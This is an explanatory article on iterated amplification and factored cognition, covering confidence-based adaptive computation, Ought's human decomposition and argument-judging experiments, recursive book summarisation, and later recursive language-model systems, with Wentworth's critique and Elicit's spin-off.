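The system uses only the fast model's confidence to decide when to run the slow process. Even a perfect slow process could not raise the chance of a correct answer by more than the fast model's chance of being wrong, so the system runs it only when confidence is below 90%. If the fast model's confidence is accurate for each kind of problem, the system runs the slow process on exactly the 30 hard problems.

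| Policy | Expected correct answers | Slow runs | Net score per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 83.6 | 0 | 0.836 |
| Always slow | 95.6 | 100 | 0.856 |
| Slow on hard problems only | 95.6 | 30 | 0.926 |
| Same rule, but overconfident on half the hard problems | 89.6 | 15 | 0.881 |
| Same rule, but overconfident on all the hard problems | 83.6 | 0 | 0.836 |

If the fast model reports 95% confidence on the hard problems, the system never runs the slow process and the whole gain disappears.

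The model's confidence also has to separate easy problems from hard ones, even if it is well calibrated on average. A model that reported 83.6% confidence on every problem would match its overall accuracy, but the system would then run the slow process every time and score 0.856.

Low confidence also doesn't show that more computation will help. If the slow process were also right only half the time on ten of the hard problems, the system would waste ten slow runs. *Machine Learning Projects on IDA* describes the right inputs for extra computation as "hard but solvable". If the choice of when to use the slow process were trained end to end, the system could learn to recognise these inputs, because training would compare both answers. However, this requires a slow run on every training problem.

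Evans and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues, who found that image-recognition networks were poorly calibrated by default, though a simple adjustment after training did much to correct this. Such an adjustment might not work on problems harder than those used to fit it, and IDA is meant to solve those harder problems.

It was also unclear whether adaptive computation was needed at all. AlphaZero spent a fixed share of its remaining time on each move, however difficult the position. Evans and colleagues list one study in which networks that took a fixed number of steps did about as well as networks that learned when to stop. In another, learning when to stop improved a Transformer's results on a set of reasoning tasks. The project would therefore compare adaptive methods with fixed amounts of computation and with simple rules for using more computation on harder problems.

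### Adaptive computation in later language models

Language models can now vary their computation by writing more text before they answer. Nye and colleagues gave this as one reason for using a scratchpad. A Transformer does a fixed amount of work if it answers immediately, but can do more on a harder problem if it writes out its steps first. In their experiments, though, the algorithm that the model had learned to imitate determined the length of the scratchpad, with no separate decision about whether the steps were worth writing.

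Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers taught Code World Model how long to reason. At first, its developers reduced the reward for correct answers longer than about 8,000 tokens. They gradually raised this threshold until the penalty ended after 10,000 training steps, when the threshold reached the maximum length of 64,000 tokens. This resembles the end-to-end option in Project 3, because the model learned from results instead of following a confidence rule. But Project 3 would keep penalizing computation, while Code World Model finished its training with only a maximum length.

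Its results on CruxEval show how many tokens choosing the right method for each question could save. Reasoning in words used an average of 1,164 tokens, and a full trace used 497. Direct answers were right for about two-thirds of the questions, so a perfect selector could have skipped the longer methods on those. The researchers instead tested each method on the whole benchmark.

*CWM* also reports gains from repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the model solved 53.9% with one attempt at each. It solved 65.8% when it wrote 16 candidate solutions per problem and chose among them using tests, some of which it had written itself. The number of candidates was the same for easy and hard problems.

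A method for competition mathematics adapts a little more. It starts several attempts at once, stops when the first three finish, and takes the most common answer among them. It was about as accurate as a vote among all the attempts and used much less computation. Attempts at easy problems tend to finish sooner, so those problems take less computation without the system having to estimate its own confidence.

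These methods lengthen or repeat an attempt at the whole problem. They do not build an explicit tree of sub-problems, so a system cannot choose which parts to split further and which to answer directly, as it would in Project 3.

The neural debugger is closer in this respect, because each function call is a separate sub-problem that the model can step into or over. Beck and colleagues found that sampling several answers partly made up for the errors in long jumps. They suggest testing whether the model's uncertainty is a good basis for deciding when to jump to a function's result, so that harder programs receive more computation. That would apply Project 3's confidence rule to the kind of traces used in Project 2, but they have not tried it.

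## Ought's factored cognition and experiments on text

School algebra and program traces are very different from the reasoning in ordinary language that IDA would probably need for alignment. For work on that kind of reasoning, Evans and colleagues directed readers to preliminary experiments at Ought and OpenAI in which people took the place of the model. Ought wanted to know whether a group can solve a hard problem when each person sees only a small piece of it. If people cannot do this, they cannot provide decompositions for a model to learn from.

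Stuhlmüller explained the approach in a talk for Ought in spring 2018, when Christiano and Evans sat on its board. Each question has a workspace, where one person can answer it, take notes or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question goes to someone else, who has perhaps 15 minutes and doesn't see the rest of the problem. People can pass along references to long documents, so a question can be about a book that none of them has time to read.

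In the resulting tree of questions, people carry out the amplification. In the distillation stage, a model would learn to imitate them and eventually to replace whole branches of the tree. Stuhlmüller pointed out that in an exponentially large tree, automating even 90% of the steps would leave far too many for people to do. The model would also have to recognise which steps to leave to a person, which is close to the calibration problem in Project 3. Ought had studied this separately by trying to predict people's slow, considered judgements, but found it hard to make non-trivial predictions.

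Workspaces can run any algorithm, so in principle they can handle arithmetic. Stuhlmüller gave a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook as an example of a hard case. A student who reaches that page has built up concepts and habits over many easier problems, and Stuhlmüller was unsure how a series of contributors who each work for 15 minutes could replace those concepts and habits.

### People solving problems in pieces

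Late in 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions on Mosaic, its web app for splitting questions into trees. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of the sessions, participants worked on reading questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, usually with 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few.

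In its winter 2018 progress update, Ought attributed part of the difficulty to time limits, which made people frantic. It preferred to limit how much text could pass in and out of a workspace, for example to 400 characters. Its tentative view was that getting factored cognition to work seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

In a second app, Relay, each participant spent ten minutes on a programming puzzle from the website Project Euler, then left notes for the next person. Participants did not have to split the puzzle into parts. Ninety-eight people signed up, made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, and solved four of the puzzles.

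That figure is hard to interpret. The average puzzle received seven turns, or about 70 minutes of work, and 15 of the 40 had fewer than five. Some participants could not have solved such puzzles alone, and strangers sometimes introduced bugs that the people after them did not expect. There was no comparison group working alone, so it is unclear how many of the 36 failures came from dividing up the work. Ought described both sets of trials as "exploratory experiments", meant to improve its methods and not to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition.

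### From producing answers to judging them

These trials were factored generation: participants split up the work of producing an answer. In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, in which they split up the work of judging answers that somebody else has produced. Instead of listing the nouns in a sentence, for example, a participant would decide which of two proposed lists was better. Ought gave four reasons in its October 2019 update:

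- If an expert or a model can already produce good answers, there is no need to reproduce them by decomposition. People only need a way to judge them.
- Judging is often easier than producing, as with a completed Sudoku.
- Factored generation needed extremely large trees for any interesting task. Ought could have asked experts to fill in the easy branches and adversaries to choose which others to expand, but that would already have been close to factored evaluation.
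- A demonstration shows a model what to do, but if the model cannot copy it exactly, it does not show which of two imperfect attempts is better. Judgements can supply that training signal.

The last reason applies to all three of the 2019 projects, since they would train models by imitation.

In Ought's new experiments, a judge received a question about a music review from the website Pitchfork but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other a wrong but plausible one, and neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six follow-up questions before choosing. Each follow-up question also received two competing answers, and a different judge chose between them in the same way.

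By October 2019, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably find the honest answer. One tree had not reached a decision after more than two months, 42 sub-questions, and 195 assignments shared among 22 people. Ought then introduced a version in which the two experts agreed on a single branch to explore. It had also hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win. Many of the strategies they tried suited only this game, so Ought's staff decided to devise strategies themselves.

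### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought published its most careful test, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, in January 2020. The researchers included Saunders, Evans and Stuhlmüller. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims, each supported by quotations. Another expert added quotations to rebut it.

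Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim, while others assumed the subclaims were true and judged whether the main claim followed. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 of these claim trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgements. It tested each claim alone (depth 0), with quotations (depth 1), and with subclaims and quotations (depth 2). In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

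| Version | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, and rejected 14 other true claims. Ought mainly wanted to avoid accepting false claims, so it cared most about precision.

These numbers are optimistic because Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data. The best rule at depth 2 took almost the lowest estimate any judge gave for a step and passed the step if that estimate was above 23%. A more natural rule, which took the 25th percentile and required more than 50%, reduced precision to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51. The results also don't establish that depth 2 was better than depth 1, even though depth-2 judges sometimes had more text to read.

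The errors are more informative about factored cognition than the scores are. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", but meant that they were immature adults. Several remarks in the review made this clear, including one that a character had graduated from college, but no short quotation did. Some true claims failed similarly, because a paragraph can give a clear impression of a film that no single sentence in it conveys. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step and often did not notice when evidence was missing.

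Ought staff who knew the experiment's purpose wrote both the claims and the arguments, and were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. The method still struggled, which is some evidence that they had not picked easy cases. Ought hoped eventually to use depth-5 trees and to judge claims about whole collections of books, but its *Updates* lists no later experiment of this kind.

### Ought's work with GPT-2

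Saunders joined Ought as a research intern in May 2019 and led its machine learning work. Ought used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to split up questions such as "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?", which came from a dataset called Complex Web Questions. The system sent the sub-questions to Google and combined the replies. It answered about 30% of the dataset correctly.

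Ought also trained GPT-2 on human decompositions of estimation problems. To estimate the number of cells in a tiny frog, for instance, the model should produce steps that find the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell, then divide the first by the second. On problems held back from training, its steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. This may understate its ability, since an estimate can often be broken down in more than one sensible way. Ought called the two results weak initial evidence that training general language models to decompose problems might be promising.

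In a third study, Ought examined how much data such training would need. Earlier research had found that a model's error falls as a power law when the dataset grows, so each halving of the error requires multiplying the dataset by the same factor. Ought reproduced the pattern on small decomposition tasks, including mathematical word problems. It used early measurements to choose a more structured format for the estimation data.

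This was the closest Ought came to the 2019 proposal. GPT-2 learned from human examples to split questions written in ordinary language. Evans and colleagues wanted this kind of learning for problems where nobody can write a decomposition algorithm. The data study addressed a cost that the 2018 experiments had avoided by having a program do the splitting. But none of this was one of the three proposed projects. Google answered the web sub-questions, and Ought did not report training a model to give the combined answers directly, so there was no distillation.

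### Summarising whole books

The first large test on text came from OpenAI. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels far too long for the model to read at once. Their paper, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, which Christiano co-authored, presents the method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition.

A simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. Human labellers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, looking only at the text the model had received for that step. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting judgements on whole books without decomposition would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

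They tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020, which it had not seen in training. Labellers who had read the books gave a score of 6 out of 7 to over 5% of the best model's summaries, and 5 out of 7 to over 15%. Human summaries sometimes received the same scores but were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any individual step, because mistakes at lower levels carried upwards. Some mistakes came from splitting the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A summary can also lose a theme that develops through details too minor to appear in the chapter summaries.

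The model trained on human labels at every level, whereas in IDA it would train on its own combined answers. Wu and colleagues considered distilling the process into a single call from book to summary, but the model would have needed to read far more text at once. Distillation would also have saved little computation, since most of it went into reading the original passages. The number of calls grows roughly in proportion to the length of the book, so distillation would not have replaced an exponentially large tree of calls.

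### Decomposition written by developers

Ought returned to decomposition with stronger models. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2023) used it to answer questions about scientific papers for Elicit, Ought's AI research assistant. In the acknowledgements, they thank Christiano and Evans for ideas about decomposition.

Despite the similar name, this is a way of writing software rather than training a model. A developer splits a task into several model calls, compares the results with known correct answers, finds the step that failed and improves it. On papers that the developers had not used for this, accuracy rose as follows:

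| Task | Elicit's existing method | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Reporting how well patients kept to a treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

The placebo result comes from only 20 trials. Reppert and colleagues attribute most of the improvement across the tasks to better use of long documents. Elicit's existing method gave the model one paragraph, often the wrong one. The revised versions found more of the relevant text and, on the last two tasks, also showed the model examples of good answers. Detecting whether a trial used a placebo needed little reasoning, since a keyword search was right 94% of the time, compared with 98% for the full decomposition. The keyword search scored only 10% on describing the placebo.

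These systems decomposed questions only when answering them. Reppert and colleagues list distillation as future work that could make long chains of calls cheaper.

### Models that call themselves

By late 2025, models could write their own decompositions. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored a long text in a programming environment instead of giving it to the model directly. The model writes code to inspect the text, cut it up and call a language model on the pieces. At greater recursion depths, the called models can also write code and make further calls.

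The table shows results on two tasks. OOLONG requires classifying nearly every entry in a long list and adding up the results, while OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly every pair of entries. GPT-5 used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, for its sub-calls.

| Method | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct call | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
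| Code, no sub-calls | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Sub-calls to depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Sub-calls to depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Sub-calls to depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Much of the gain on pairs came from being able to write code at all, but GPT-5 kept improving as it split the task further. Qwen3-Coder did best with one level of sub-calls. It often made syntax errors, and deeper recursion gave it more chances to make them.

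Human advice about decomposition still helped. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% when it answered directly, 50.6% when it could call itself, and 65.6% when the researchers also gave it hints on how to split the problems.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the work with other models. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% on OOLONG in a direct call, 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2. DeepSeek v3.2 scored zero, 42.1% and 33.7%. But Wang examined an early run that scored zero and found that DeepSeek had found the answers but written them in the wrong format, so the improvement may owe little to better reasoning. Each score comes from a single run of 20 questions. The harm from unnecessary splitting is clearer. Answering directly, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to find a phrase hidden in a long text and was always right, while at depth 2 it took 344.5 seconds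 and was right 70% of the time. A system that could choose between fast and slow methods, as in Project 3, would ideally have answered directly.

Zhang and colleagues did no training in their main experiments. Separately, they trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a larger model splitting up long texts, which improved its scores by a median of 28%. This resembles the stage of IDA in which a model imitates demonstrations of decomposition, except that a larger model replaces the human. The small model still made sub-calls at test time rather than learning to answer directly.

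### Wentworth's objection

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth cited Ought's results in an argument against relying on problem factorisation. He argued that large organisations already divide difficult work among many people, and do it badly. Defenders of IDA could reply that its parts would not have the office politics or conflicting interests of a company's employees. Wentworth answered that the parts in most of these schemes imitate humans, so he expected them to have the same problems.

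One critic thought he was claiming that adding people to a project brings no benefit, and objected that this is plainly false. Bureaucracy wastes effort, but companies regularly achieve things no individual could, often because different teams work on different parts.

That reply refutes the strongest version of the objection, but it isn't enough to show that factored cognition works. Employees spend years learning how their company works, while Ought's participants had minutes and were not supposed to know the rest of the problem. So the success of companies is poor evidence that problems can be solved by dividing them into very small pieces.

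Ought's results are also weaker evidence for Wentworth than they first appear. The four solved Relay puzzles show little without a comparison group, and the SAT sessions ended before most trees were finished. The 2020 study supports him better, because ambiguous quotations and missing context caused errors even in short arguments. Later models did some tasks well with sub-calls, mostly ones such as sorting a long list, where each piece makes sense alone. The novels caused more trouble, and their passages often depend on context from elsewhere in the book.

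### Ought's turn to Elicit

Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and began building Elicit. The software first helped forecasters estimate probabilities and track their beliefs, and later became a research assistant that finds academic papers and answers questions about them. In Ought's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, the team still called Elicit's design "an implementation of factored cognition", because it supervised the steps of reasoning as well as the final answers.

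In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had made Elicit a separate public benefit corporation, sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of the staff. Evans, Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, as Ought's independent board, approved the sale. The new company raised $9 million in venture funding, and Ought kept a stake in it.
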